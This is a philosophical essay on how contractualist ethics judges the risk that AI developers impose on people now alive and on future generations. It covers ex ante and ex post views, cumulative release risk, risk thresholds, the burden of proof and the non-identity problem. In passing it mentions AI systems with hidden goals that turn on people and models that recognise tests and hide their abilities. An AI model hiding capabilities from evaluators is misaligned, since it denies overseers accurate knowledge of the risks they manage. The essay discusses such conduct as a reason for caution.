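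In general, suppose outcome i has probability pᵢ and gives every person the same value vᵢ. The worst-off position is then worth p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …, and so is every named person's prospect. So if the danger and the benefits are shared equally, an ex post view that discounts outcomes by their probability makes exactly the same comparison as the ex ante view, whatever the risk. This assumes that neither view gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. The match is also only approximate for real people, because their ages and health differ.

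A contractualist could say that anyone the AI might kill has a complaint with the full weight of a death, however unlikely that death is. Losing 40 years of life is worse than missing out on 20 more, so this view would forbid the project whether the risk was 10% or one in a billion.

The undiscounted view also becomes extremely permissive if the benefit is large enough. With Bostrom's 1,400 years in place of 60, someone left without the AI would miss 1,360 years, while a victim would lose only 40. If a missed year counts as much as a lost one, the view permits building even at a 99% risk of extinction. A contractualist could avoid this by saying that death is worse than missing any number of extra years, but that would forbid even the one-in-a-billion risk, however large the benefit. Neither result is believable, so people exposed to a shared risk of extinction shouldn't base their objection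 on the size of the loss alone. Endörfer himself accepts that the ex post view may discount complaints when no victim is foreseeable.

### When some people die and others gain

The two views differ again if AI kills only some people. Suppose an AI system would give every survivor another 20 years of life, but would also help terrorists release a virus that kills 1% of humanity, or 80 million people. Suppose first that the pandemic is certain and nobody knows who will die.

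Each person then has a 99% chance of living another 60 years, so they can expect 59.4 years, far more than the 40 they would have without the AI. The ex ante view therefore permits developers to build it. On the ex post view, the 80 million victims will each lose 40 years, while each of the others would miss out on only 20 years if developers held back. The victims' complaint is stronger, so on this view developers may not build the system.

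If the pandemic instead has a 10% chance of happening, each person can expect 59.94 years, and the worst-off position is worth 54 years. Both are better than the 40 years each person would have without AI, so the ex ante view and the discounted ex post view both permit building the system. With these figures, the worst-off position becomes worse than having no AI only when the pandemic's probability rises above one in three. Above two in three, the complaint of people in that position is stronger than the 20-year complaint of those who would benefit, and the discounted ex post view forbids the system.

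The table sets out these cases. Without AI, everyone would have 40 years left.

| Danger from building the system | What each person can expect | Value of the worst-off position | Full-information principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent one-in-a-million risk of death | 60 years, less about half an hour | Practically nothing | Against building, if we ignore the chance that nobody dies |
| Shared one-in-a-million risk of extinction | 60 years, less about half an hour | 60 years, less about half an hour | Silent |
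| 10% risk of extinction | 54 years | 54 years | Silent |
| Certain pandemic that kills 1% | 59.4 years | Nothing | Against building |
| 10% risk of that pandemic | 59.94 years | 54 years | Silent |

The discounted ex post view is based on how badly the worst-off person would do. That person dies whether a pandemic kills 80 million people or humanity goes extinct, so the worst-off position is worth 54 years under a 10% risk of either. To explain why extinction would be worse, contractualists need some way to count the other deaths, as Scanlon now does when he says the lifeguard should save the five.

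The certain pandemic in the last column is like Teresa's choice between the medicines. Each possible state of the world has its own list of 80 million victims. If Teresa would refuse to let those people die so that others could gain 20 years, she would refuse whichever list she saw, so she should refuse now, before seeing one.

Extinction differs from that choice because full information could change Teresa's mind. She would want developers to build a system she knew would be safe, and to stop if she knew it would kill everyone. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that their argument implies nothing when everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated. The principle also implies nothing about the 10% risk of a pandemic, since Teresa would approve of the system if she knew there would be no pandemic.

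Taken literally, the principle doesn't even forbid the independent risk. It applies only when Teresa would make the same choice in every state with a nonzero probability, and there is a 1-in-10³⁴⁷⁴ chance that nobody dies. It seems absurd for so small a chance to matter. Steuwer makes a similar point about a coin toss that will harm one of two people unless the coin lands on its edge. But if Teresa may ignore very improbable states, she needs a threshold for how improbable they must be, and the principle doesn't include one.

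Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also offer an extension of the principle, on which you should choose an option you could never regret over one you might. A developer should therefore always adopt a safeguard that might prevent a death and burdens nobody. But most real safeguards take time, and someone who knew the system was already safe would regret the delay.

### If the system is already safe or deadly

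Steuwer offers a third view, on which we discount complaints by objective chance but not by our ignorance. He explains the difference with a coin. Before you toss it, there is a real 50% chance of heads. Once it has landed and you have covered it, you may still say 50%, but the result is settled and the figure describes only what you don't know.

Steuwer defends this view by considering what a president could say to the victims of a policy. If dust will kill the one Californian with a particular gene, she can address that person without knowing their name, because the carrier already exists. If a roulette wheel will pick the victim, she can only address whoever the ball hits, and before the spin that isn't any particular person. Suppose she spares that unknown victim by letting Bob Johnson lose his leg. The wheel is then never spun, so if Bob asked whom he lost his leg for, there would be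 no answer.

He also thinks dooming someone is worse than exposing them to bad luck. He cites a wartime story, which Anatol Rapoport told but couldn't vouch for, about an air base where only one pilot in four survived his missions. Commanders could have saved more pilots by sending half of them on one-way flights, with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, and sparing the rest. They refused. Steuwer adds a version in which all the pilots take off without knowing who has the full bomb load. As far as each pilot knows, his risk of death has fallen from 75% to 50%, but Steuwer thinks sending them would still be wrong because half have no chance of returning.

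Steuwer argues that outcomes can be a matter of chance even if physics settles everything in advance, because moral theories should consider chance at the level at which people act. You can choose to toss a coin, but you can't choose the exact force that makes it land heads. At that level, road deaths are a matter of chance, so he can permit ordinary driving, whereas a fatal reaction caused by someone's genes is already determined.

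Some dangers from AI may be settled before launch in the same way. If training has given a system a goal that will lead it to turn on people, launching it is like uncovering a coin that has already landed. A developer who says there is a 10% risk may mean that, on the evidence, there is a 10% chance that this system will certainly kill everyone and a 90% chance that it won't kill anyone. Everyone has a complaint of full strength against the launch if the system will kill them, but nobody does if it won't.

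Steuwer's main cases don't cover this situation, because the government in them knows that the dust will kill somebody, while the developer doesn't know whether there will be any victims. But Steuwer wants contractualism to guide choices on the available evidence, so the natural extension is to weigh the two possibilities by how likely they are. That again gives each person 54 years, as the other two views do. Refusing to weigh them would mean banning every new medicine that might, for all we know, be certain to kill someone.

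To test whether it matters that the outcome is already settled, suppose the pilots all fly in one plane, and there is a 50% chance that a mechanic has already left it without enough fuel for the return journey. The alternative is a 75% risk of death from enemy fire. It would be odd for the commander to choose the 75% risk just because the amount of fuel is already fixed. The original story probably troubles us because half the pilots would die so that the others could stay at home. In the single plane, nobody is traded for anyone else, and the same is true of a shared risk of extinction.

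Steuwer's distinction does matter for the pandemic. If the pandemic is certain and a gene determines who will die, the carriers have no chance of surviving, and Steuwer's view forbids the system. If who dies depends on chance meetings with infected people, everyone has a real 99% chance of surviving, and his view permits it. Actual epidemics would fall between these cases, since catching a virus is partly luck and surviving it depends partly on the body you already have. Whether terrorists release the virus depends on human decisions, which Steuwer treats as open, like an election.

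A settled danger also differs from a roulette spin because research might reveal it in advance. Nobody can find out beforehand where a truly random ball will land, but if a system already has hidden goals, better tests or studies of its internal workings might find them. Under the full-information principle, learning the names of the pandemic's victims would leave Teresa's decision unchanged, but learning whether a system will cause extinction could reverse it. So a developer that skips an affordable test can't defend itself by saying it gave everyone a 90% chance, because they never had that chance if the system was already going to kill them.

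## Is there a risk too small to object to?

People accept a one-in-a-million risk of death from a day's driving without worrying about it. But if a company released an AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths, which Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". Each person's risk is the same in both cases. For someone with 40 years left to live, that risk equals an expected loss of about 21 minutes of life. Contractualists compare complaints one person at a time, so if nobody can object to that expected loss from driving, it is hard to see how anybody could object to the same loss from the model.

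### A hundred million weak complaints

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, draws an uncomfortable conclusion from this reasoning. She imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI safety research in a country of 100 million people, who face a one-in-a-million risk of an AI disaster that would kill them all. The research would halve that risk, which would save 50 lives on average, five times as many as the treatment.

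Ex ante, each patient has a complaint about near-certain death, while each citizen has one about an extra one-in-two-million chance of dying, so the patients' complaints are far stronger. The citizens' complaints are no stronger ex post, because the risk is shared and almost certainly nobody will die. Curran therefore discounts each citizen's complaint about death by 99.99995%, which leaves one two-millionth of its full weight, the same as ex ante.

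Some contractualists would let the citizens add their complaints together. Curran replies that people may combine weaker complaints against a stronger one only if the weaker ones are strong enough to be relevant to it. She suggests that a weaker complaint is relevant only if someone would be allowed to refuse the smaller burden when accepting it would spare another person the larger one. In her example, a man sees a child choking on the far side of a road with poor visibility. He ought to cross, although there is a tiny chance that a car will kill him. Since he may not put his own tiny risk ahead of the child's life, she concludes that tiny risks, however many people face them, don't count against near-certain death.

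She isn't happy with this conclusion, because it would also count against much of what governments do about rare natural disasters. She suspects that no moral theory can consistently justify both rescuing people like Jones and guarding against catastrophes.

Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* draws a practical conclusion. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that supplies bednets. The argument has three steps:

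1. Contractualists should prevent a few grave harms before any number of tiny ones, as in Jones's case.
2. The same goes for probabilities. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people have a 1% chance each. You can remove her risk or all of theirs. Helping the 200 would save two lives on average and helping Amy only half a life, but you should probably help Amy.
3. Bednets may lower each possible recipient's risk of death only slightly, but a project to prevent extinction lowers anyone's risk by far less. A common assumption is that such a project might cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000.

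So a contractualist with money to give should buy bednets. Rethink Priorities concedes that even a contractualist should put preventing deaths from AI first if AI is likely enough to kill people now alive and a donor can reduce that risk by enough.

### From helping to endangering

Both arguments are about whom to help, whereas a developer is deciding whether to create a danger. There are good reasons to think this changes the answer. Curran says the citizens' complaints are weak mainly because a donor can do so little about distant risks, not because the risks are small. A developer that holds back a dangerous model prevents all the risk its release would have added. At a 10% risk of death, someone with 40 years left would lose four of them in expectation, so their complaint would no longer be weak. Causing harm also seems harder to justify than failing to prevent it. Rethink Priorities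 makes that comparison in passing when it says that Jones's rescuers, who would inflict a small loss on every viewer, have more to justify than people who leave small harms unprevented.

Still, imposing some tiny risks is plainly all right. Curran describes a new flight path over a remote island with one inhabitant. The route would shorten many journeys but create a very small chance that a plane will fall on him. If that chance is one in a billion and he has 40 years left, he loses little more than a second of expected life, and a traveller who saves an hour has a much stronger claim. Curran uses the case against anyone who would compare a death with an hour's delay first and consider the probability only afterwards. Anyone who did so would have to forbid the route however safe the planes were.

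Now suppose that eight billion people live on the island, the risk rises to one in a million, and a single crash would kill them all. Each islander's expected loss is 21 minutes of life, so if we compare people one by one, a single traveller who saves an hour still has the strongest claim. Strict pairwise comparison would let a developer risk everyone's life to save one person an hour. We can avoid this result by adding up complaints of similar size. Because 21 minutes is not trivial beside an hour, the complaints of eight billion islanders can be added together, and they outweigh the traveller's.

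This result is harder to avoid if the gain is one child's life. By Curran's test, nobody may refuse a one-in-a-million risk to save a child, so the islanders' complaints don't count and the gamble goes ahead, even though it kills 8,000 people on average. This case extends hers, and it suggests that an argument about helping people permits too much when applied to endangering them.

Contractualists can reply without adding up different people's objections, because they judge principles rather than single acts. A principle that lets anyone endanger all of humanity to save one life would apply whenever somebody was dying, and about 170,000 people die every day. If each death prompted one such gamble, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving five days. Every person can object to that on their own behalf, and no objection could be stronger. The man at the roadside differs because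 he risks only his own life and will rarely come across a choking child.

### Where could the line go?

A risk limit of zero would rule out every action. Häggström points out that even crossing the street could set off a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo did in 1914. He puts the chance of this above 1 in 10³⁰ and would not object to an AI model that carried a risk that small. But he would object if a taxi driver offered to save five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

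One proposal is to ignore any probability below some threshold. Rethink Priorities thinks contractualists may be entitled to do this, because they discount harms to work out what people could reasonably accept and needn't obey the axioms of a particular decision theory. It would sound strained to tell a child with malaria that you had spent the money on a minuscule reduction in the chance that a malicious AI would torment people in the future. That seems right, but a developer could easily get round a fixed threshold. If it were allowed to ignore any risk below one in a million, it could divide a project into a million steps, each just under the limit, and end up with about a 63% chance of killing everyone.

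Another approach is to compare new risks with ones we already face. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) discusses an "asteroid test" that some people involved in approving particle colliders had considered. An asteroid impact has about a one in a billion chance of wiping out humanity each year, so perhaps an experiment less dangerous than that is acceptable. Kent, a physicist, doesn't see why an existing risk should justify adding another that we could easily avoid. Nearly everyone alive will die within 120 years anyway, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could hardly defend itself by saying that it added little to the total number of deaths.

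Kent prefers to compare the risk of extinction with the risks that safety regulators accept. British guidelines on nuclear waste called for keeping the risk to the most exposed people below one in a million a year. Kent reads this as a limit on the chance of killing about five people. He calculates that an equally strict limit on an accident that would kill all six billion people then alive would keep its probability below about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year.

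A contractualist could read the same guidelines differently. Each person near the waste site faces a risk of up to one in a million a year, so the guidelines seem to allow everyone to face that much risk of extinction. The two readings differ by a factor of a billion. I think the contractualist reading is too permissive as it stands, because few people live near more than one waste site, while everyone is exposed to every project that could cause extinction. A thousand such projects, each with a one-in-a-million annual risk, would give everyone a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying each year, about seven times the risk from road traffic. The limit for each project has to be well below one in a million to allow for the other projects, though not necessarily as low as Kent's figure.

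The computer scientist Scott Aaronson named a far higher number in *Should GPT exist?* in 2023, while he was working on AI safety at OpenAI. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and said his own might be as high as 2%. Some readers mistook this for his estimate of the danger. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he corrected them and gave his actual estimate, which was also about 2%. He thought the AI race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. By 2025 he was more worried, and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about the book of that name, he urged governments to be more cautious.

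The Faust parameter is hard to fault as a statement of the risk one man would accept for himself. A 2% risk shortens the expected life of someone with 40 years left by nearly ten months, and he might accept that if he longs to know what preceded the Big Bang. But his neighbour would lose the same ten months, and she may not care about the Big Bang. To justify the risk to her, he would need to point to something she has reason to want, such as protection from other disasters.

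Häggström won't give his own Faust parameter, except to say that it is far above 1 in 10³⁰ and far below the present danger from AI, which he puts at 10% or more. He takes the 8,000 expected deaths very seriously but doesn't think they settle the question by themselves. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss reminds him of Pascal's Wager, in which the smallest chance of heaven outweighs everything on Earth, and decision theorists still disagree about whether such calculations make sense. He also worries about how developers would use a specific value for the parameter.

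### Thirty-five releases

Häggström observes that if a 2% risk is acceptable for one model, it would presumably be acceptable for the next one too, and for every competitor's models. The chance of surviving n releases at 2% each is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 35th release. The table shows the chance of a catastrophe by the 35th release if the risk per release is 2% or lower.

| Risk per release | After 10 releases | After 35 releases | After 100 releases | Releases until catastrophe is more likely than not |
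|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 51% | 87% | 35 |
| 0.5% | 5% | 16% | 39% | 139 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 693 |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.0035% | 0.01% | About 693,000 |

These figures assume that each release brings a separate danger. They would be too high if the 2% mostly reflected doubt about AI in general. Suppose there is a 2% chance that all models of a certain kind are deadly and a 98% chance that none are. Then the first release carries the whole risk, and the next 34 add nothing. Developers can't rely on this argument for long, though, because each new model can do things that its predecessors couldn't, and the earlier models' good behaviour is little evidence that those new abilities are safe.

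The benefits of successive releases can add up along with the risks, as a developer might reply, but the total can still leave someone worse off. Suppose each release gives the woman with 40 years left one more year, at a 2% risk of catastrophe. The first release slightly raises the number of years she can expect, since 0.98 × 41 is just over 40. But if we ignore the time between releases, all 35 together leave her with an expected 37 years, three fewer than with no releases. Each added year gives her more to lose from the next release. Once she has 49 years left, a 2% risk takes away as many expected years as another release would add.

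A person exposed to frontier AI faces the total risk from every company's models. If each model has its own risk limit, her total risk grows with the number of models, even if every developer stays within the limit. It would make more sense to set one limit for the whole programme and divide it among the models than to justify each act or model separately. If a 2% risk were acceptable for all 35 releases together, each could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700. A company can't enforce such a limit on its rivals, but it can work out what the total risk would be if they all behaved as it does.

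Such a limit would have to supplement Frick's test of each step. Otherwise, a developer could use up most of the limit on one reckless release that brings hardly any benefit.

### Who has to show that the risk is small?

Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them concluded that this was very unlikely, but their report, dated the year after the test, still called further work on the subject "highly desirable". Häggström compares this to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which said the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources without help. OpenAI released the model even though the report also said more research was needed.

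The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said later that he would have stopped the bomb test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had probably made the figure up "off the top of his head", and that it was far too high.

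Kent mainly criticizes the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared that it would create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could consume the Earth in a runaway reaction. Physicists had convincing theoretical reasons to think this wouldn't happen, but two teams also looked for astronomical evidence. The Moon, for example, has survived similar collisions caused by cosmic rays for 4.5 billion years.

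From the observed rate of exploding stars, one team calculated that the chance of a quick catastrophe during the collider's ten-year life was at most 2 in 100 million. With six billion people alive, that limit allows up to 120 expected deaths. The other team's weakest limit, 1 in 100,000, allows up to 60,000. The first team called its result "safe and stringent" and said the collider could safely run for 500 million years, but at the limit it had calculated, a run that long would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The other team's first draft described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but the team withdrew the remark after Kent objected.

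An upper limit only shows how high the risk could be, and the real risk may well have been zero. But Kent argues that anyone who relies on a limit alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were exactly that high. He is confident that no government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. Contractualists can't treat 120 expected deaths as any one person's complaint, since each person's expected loss is only about 25 seconds of life. They can still accept his rule, because it is about what counts as reassurance rather than how to add up deaths.

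AI developers are worse placed than the physicists were, because they have no theory that rules out a disaster and no evidence comparable to the Moon's survival. A clean record so far is weak evidence of safety. Even if every release carried a 2% risk, there would be a 49% chance that 35 releases would pass without disaster. Developers test their models, but Häggström objects that no set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a model clever enough to recognise a test may hide what it can do.

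He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. Contractualists have good reason to agree. If the people exposed had to prove that a system was dangerous, they would need access that only the developer can give, and the proof might come too late. Providing the evidence would take the developer time and money, which is a much smaller burden than death.

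But delay can harm other people too. In Aaronson's account, activists in the 1970s and 1980s made nuclear power so hard to approve that countries burned more fossil fuel instead, which helped bring about the climate crisis. He says some of them assumed that any reactor cheap enough to compete couldn't be safe. A fair standard of proof has to be one that a safe system could meet. Kent suggests agreeing on acceptable limits well before anyone wants to run the experiment, and involving experts who have no stake in it.

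Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already requires states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, even though scientists disagree about whether the threat exists. They base this duty on the human right to life and the precautionary principle. Under that principle, in the influential form stated in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

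Lawyers dispute whether the precautionary principle reaches that far. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as part of general international law, and some scholars think it covers only the environment. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the deeper objection that the principle can forbid both regulating and failing to regulate, since either might do serious harm. The principle also gives no way to identify risks too small to bother with, since even a 1-in-10³⁰ chance of extinction is a chance of uncertain and irreversible harm. Contractualists can take from it the more modest claim that a developer can't answer someone who fears for her life by saying that the science isn't settled.

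### When nobody agrees on the number

Rethink Priorities cites "massive disagreement" about the odds of extinction from AI as one reason to doubt that most donors should make it their priority. That disagreement is a weaker excuse for developers. Suppose the evidence leaves a developer 90% confident that the risk from its next model is one in a million, and 10% confident that it is 20%. A person's prospects depend on the average, which is just over 2%. Someone with 40 years left can therefore complain of an expected loss of nearly ten months, even though the developer sincerely believes that the danger is probably negligible.

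Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is below 3%. An average can be a poor guide to what is most likely. But the developer's next model will kill people only if the unlikely, frightening possibility is true, so a fair account of the risk they face must include it.

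The strength of a complaint depends on the evidence that the developer could have gathered at a reasonable cost, as with Frick's expensive test. So people can't strengthen their complaint by picking the most alarming estimate they can find, and they don't have to accept the developer's own figure.

Most people would have little reason to accept a release today if a few more months of research would show whether the model in the example was almost harmless or had a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

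## Can people who do not yet exist object?

A developer that skips a few months of safety research takes a gamble that affects people not yet born as well as the eight billion now alive. If AI kills everyone, no later generations will be born. If it helps a tyrant take power, the descendants of people now alive may live under his successors for centuries. If it cures most diseases, people born long from now will have longer and better lives. Contractualists have reason to distinguish among these "future generations", because only some of them will ever exist to have a complaint.

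### The people who would never be born

If humanity lasted another million years, with today's population and an average lifespan of 80, about 100 trillion more people would live. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 100 million future lives, as well as 8,000 lives of people alive today. Many philosophers think the loss of future lives is by far the worst thing about extinction. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that even a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

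Most contractualists disagree. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to people already alive, and cause them psychological trauma. She thinks a contractualist can accept only the last two. The loss of civilisation is impersonal, and Scanlon doesn't allow impersonal losses as grounds for rejecting a principle. In her view, we wrong people by ignoring their interests, and someone who never exists has no interests, so missing out on existence can't be a burden.

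Finneron-Burns's two remaining reasons are enough to condemn an AI catastrophe. Each person it killed would have as strong a complaint as any murder victim, and anyone who foresaw extinction would suffer from knowing that their children had no future. But suppose AI companions became so appealing that people stopped having children, and the last human died content in 2150. If everyone had chosen freely and nobody minded, her reasons would give no one a complaint. Frick, who also denies that merely possible people have claims, thinks humanity itself has value, which extinction would destroy. That could explain what is wrong in the companions case, but to hold this view he has to drop Scanlon's ban on impersonal values.

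Leaving out the never-born also affects how long developers should wait. Suppose another year of safety work would reduce the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9%. That would save about 8 million people now alive, on average, but 62 million would die of other causes during the year. If a successful launch would have given those 62 million very long lives, people now alive lose more from the delay than they gain from the added safety. If we also count the 100 trillion people who might live later, the year's work saves another 100 billion lives on average, so waiting looks far better. A contractualist who ignores the never-born may therefore approve a launch that Sidgwick would have called reckless.

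Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, think contractualists could give the never-born a complaint. If we knew that a child's life would contain nothing but agony, that would surely count against creating the child, for the child's own sake. They think a happy life should likewise count in favour. They use an idea from Parfit's last paper, that existing can be good for someone without being *better* for them than never existing, and that one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less. A person who would have been glad to be alive therefore gives us a reason to create them, even though nobody suffers if we don't. Beard and Kaczmarek don't claim that never existing is the same as having a life of no value. If it were, everybody who might have existed could object to whatever prevented it, and Finneron-Burns points out that "even basic,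 everyday activities would be morally wrong".

This does not seem to avoid the problem Finneron-Burns raises. A couple who decide against a third child deny somebody a whole life, and no burden on the parents is as great as the loss of 80 good years. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that claims to be created needn't be as strong as the claims of people who already exist. That may justify the couple's choice, but it also makes the never-born much less important to the case against extinction. Complaints too weak to make contraception wrong add little to the complaint of a living person whom AI would kill, unless contractualists let 100 trillion weak complaints add up.

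### Can a contractualist be a longtermist?

Longtermists think that in many situations we ought to do whatever most improves the prospects of people in the far future. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, argues that contractualists must mostly disagree, even if future people have the same kinds of complaint as we do. Even setting aside doubts about who will be born and how many, she argues, future people's complaints are weak, because almost nothing we do now makes more than a tiny difference to any one person's prospects in the far future. A patient who is about to die has a stronger complaint than any of them, as he does against the citizens in her AI safety example.

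The same argument counts against protecting a city from a volcano that probably won't erupt, so Curran looks for a way to avoid that conclusion on the ex post view. No single disaster is likely, but a government that guards against every flood, eruption and earthquake for decades can be nearly certain of saving somebody, and that person's complaint then has close to its full weight. She doubts that longtermists can say the same about catastrophes in the distant future. Flood defences rarely save lives in any one year because floods are rare, so their chance of being useful grows with time. Efforts to prevent a disaster thousands of years from now will probably fail because we can't control events that far ahead, and their chance of success doesn't grow with time. She also admits that a useless project could pass this test by being counted as part of a programme that does save lives.

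Curran's argument about how little we can do to help people in the far future is less reassuring about how much we can harm them. Suppose a developer's decision adds a 5% chance of a dictatorship that lasts forever. Anyone born under it would live an unfree life instead of a free one. A contractualist who discounts their complaint by its probability must still give it a twentieth of its full weight, far more than the tiny fractions in Curran's cases. But this assumes that the same people would have existed and been free without the dictatorship.

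### A dictatorship whose subjects would not otherwise exist

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, worries that people could use AI to seize unprecedented power and then neglect everyone else, much as medieval kings could ignore peasants. Suppose a government can put AI in charge of its police and army in 2030, or wait ten years for safeguards against misuse. It chooses 2030, and for a century people are slightly safer and richer. Then a president takes personal control of the system, and nobody can remove him or his successors. Their subjects have enough to eat and enjoy their families, but they may not choose their work, leave the country or criticise the government. Their lives are worth living, though much worse than free lives would be.

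Mina is born under this regime in 2200. The government of 2030 seems obviously to have wronged her, yet it hasn't made her worse off than she would otherwise have been. This conflict is called the non-identity problem, and it arises because the government's decision changed where people worked, whom they met and when they had children. Even a couple who would have married anyway would probably have conceived at a different moment, and so had a different child. If the government had waited, the country would have been free, but after several generations hardly anyone now living in it, including Mina, would have existed. So the decision hasn't made almost everyone around her worse off either.

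In Parfit's version, a community buries nuclear waste somewhere that is safe for three centuries and lives a little better as a result. Later, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people at about the age of 40. They would never have been born under the safer policy, and their lives were worth living, so it is hard to say whom the riskier one harmed. Someone with a person-affecting view has to leave these people out, just as Bostrom's calculation of the best time to launch leaves out everyone not yet alive.

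The problem doesn't excuse the dictator. He rules people who already exist and could free them tomorrow, so Mina can complain about him in the ordinary way. The problem helps only those who acted early enough to affect who was born, such as the ministers of 2030 and the company that sold them the system. If the dictatorship began in 2045, it wouldn't help even them, because most of the dictator's first subjects would already have been alive in 2030.

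### Does it matter that she is Mina?

In *Risking Future Generations*, Kumar (2018) argues that the community in Parfit's case does wrong the people who come later. He relies on Scanlon's idea that reasons for rejecting a principle belong to positions rather than to particular people. A government in 2030 can't know about Mina, but it can know that people will be living in the country in 2200 and will have strong reason to want to be free. A small gain for earlier generations is a poor reason to endanger that freedom. When Mina is born, she occupies the position that the government should have considered, so the complaint is hers.

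Kumar thinks we talk about risk this way all the time. A man who wants to know his chance of going bald by fifty looks at how many men like him do, without needing to know which individual facts will decide his own case. Like Suikkanen, Kumar thinks that imposing a risk on people can wrong them even if it never harms them.

Mina might be glad to be alive and so unable to wish the government had waited. Parfit imagined someone in a similar position saying that he would waive any right his mother had violated by conceiving him. Kumar replies that being unable to regret a decision doesn't make it permissible. Mina can still blame the ministers for how little they cared about whoever would live in her time.

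Kumar thinks it matters that the duty is owed to people like Mina, because we usually give duties we owe to somebody priority over general reasons to make the world better. If concern for the future were only a general reason, a politician could say that the jobs of living workers must come before preventing climate change. A developer could say the same about its duties to its customers.

Katz, in *Contractualism, person-affecting wrongness and the non-identity problem*, accepts part of this. He discusses Wilma, whose doctor tells her to take a pill for two months before conceiving because otherwise her child is more likely to be blind. She doesn't bother, and has a blind daughter, Pebbles, who loves Mozart and is happy to be alive. If Wilma had waited, she would have had a sighted son instead. Katz agrees that parents in general owe it to their future children, whoever they turn out to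 be, to take the pill, so Wilma may have acted wrongly. But he doubts that she wronged Pebbles, because Wilma can truthfully tell her that if she had waited, Pebbles would never have heard any Mozart. Pebbles could reasonably accept or reject that justification. In Katz's words, contractualism "gets around" the non-identity problem but doesn't solve it.

The philosopher Rivka Weinberg replies that Pebbles should weigh the good and bad things in her life without counting existence itself as one of the good things, so Wilma gets no credit for the Mozart. Katz finds it arbitrary to hold Wilma responsible for the blindness but not the music, since she caused both by conceiving when she did.

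He also compares Pebbles with an unconscious patient whose doctor saves her life by cutting her open without consent. The patient has reason to complain about the cut, but a much better reason to accept it. The comparison doesn't help the ministers of 2030 much. The doctor cut the patient in order to save her, whereas the ministers didn't deploy the system so that Mina could live, and would have been just as content if someone else had existed instead.

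The implications of Katz's doubts depend on whether contractualism is a theory of which acts are wrong or only of when one person wrongs another. On the first version, the ministers acted wrongly even if they wronged nobody in particular. On the second, they might defend themselves by showing that everyone under the dictatorship would be glad to be alive. This possible defence is a good reason to prefer the first version, especially since a regime with powerful AI could probably make its subjects grateful.

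Kumar's answer also has difficulties. Mina could have been free if we describe her as "someone living here in 2200", but not if we describe her as "someone born under the dictatorship". Kumar can defend the first description because it is the one the government could use when it made the decision. But comparing how people in 2200 would fare under each policy means comparing Mina's life with a stranger's, which is close to asking which future would be better for whoever lives in it. Kumar accepts that his view resembles Parfit's in this respect, though he still rejects appeals to the value of the outcome as a whole.

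He also doesn't count existence itself among the interests that belong to a position, so Mina has a complaint but the never-born do not. Oddly, this means that billions of people could object to the dictatorship even though nearly all of them are glad to be alive, while nobody could object if humanity had quietly died out among its AI companions.

### Would future people object to a delay?

People born in 2100 may live much better if superintelligence has arrived by then. Suppose they would live 80 years without it and 100 years with it. If complaints can belong to a position, such as being born in 2100, rather than to a particular person, then whoever is born that year can object to a permanent ban because they would lose 20 years of life. A contractualist can accept that complaint and still reject the complaints of people who are never born, because under a ban someone will exist in 2100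 to bear the loss, which is not true after extinction.

This combination is consistent, but it makes gambling on superintelligence look much too attractive. According to a contractualist who thinks people who are never born have no complaint, the people who would have been born in 2100 lose nothing if AI kills everyone in 2030. Building superintelligence can therefore only benefit them, whatever the risk.

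The woman with 40 years left, who would gain another 20 if AI succeeded, breaks even at a 33% risk. At a 50% risk she can expect only 30 years, so her complaint against building is that she loses ten expected years. Someone in the 2100 position has a 50% chance of getting 20 extra years, so a ban would also deprive them of ten expected years. At any risk below 50%, the complaint against a ban is stronger. The highest risk developers may impose on her therefore rises from 33% to 50%, because the comparison now includes people who have nothing to lose in a catastrophe.

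Contractualists could avoid this by counting lost existence as a loss, as Beard and Kaczmarek suggest. Somebody who would be born in 2100 would then lose a full 80 years to extinction, and would object to any risk above 20%. Or they could insist that we may not kill living people to lengthen lives that would be long enough without AI. Contractualists would need to defend either change on grounds other than wanting this particular answer.

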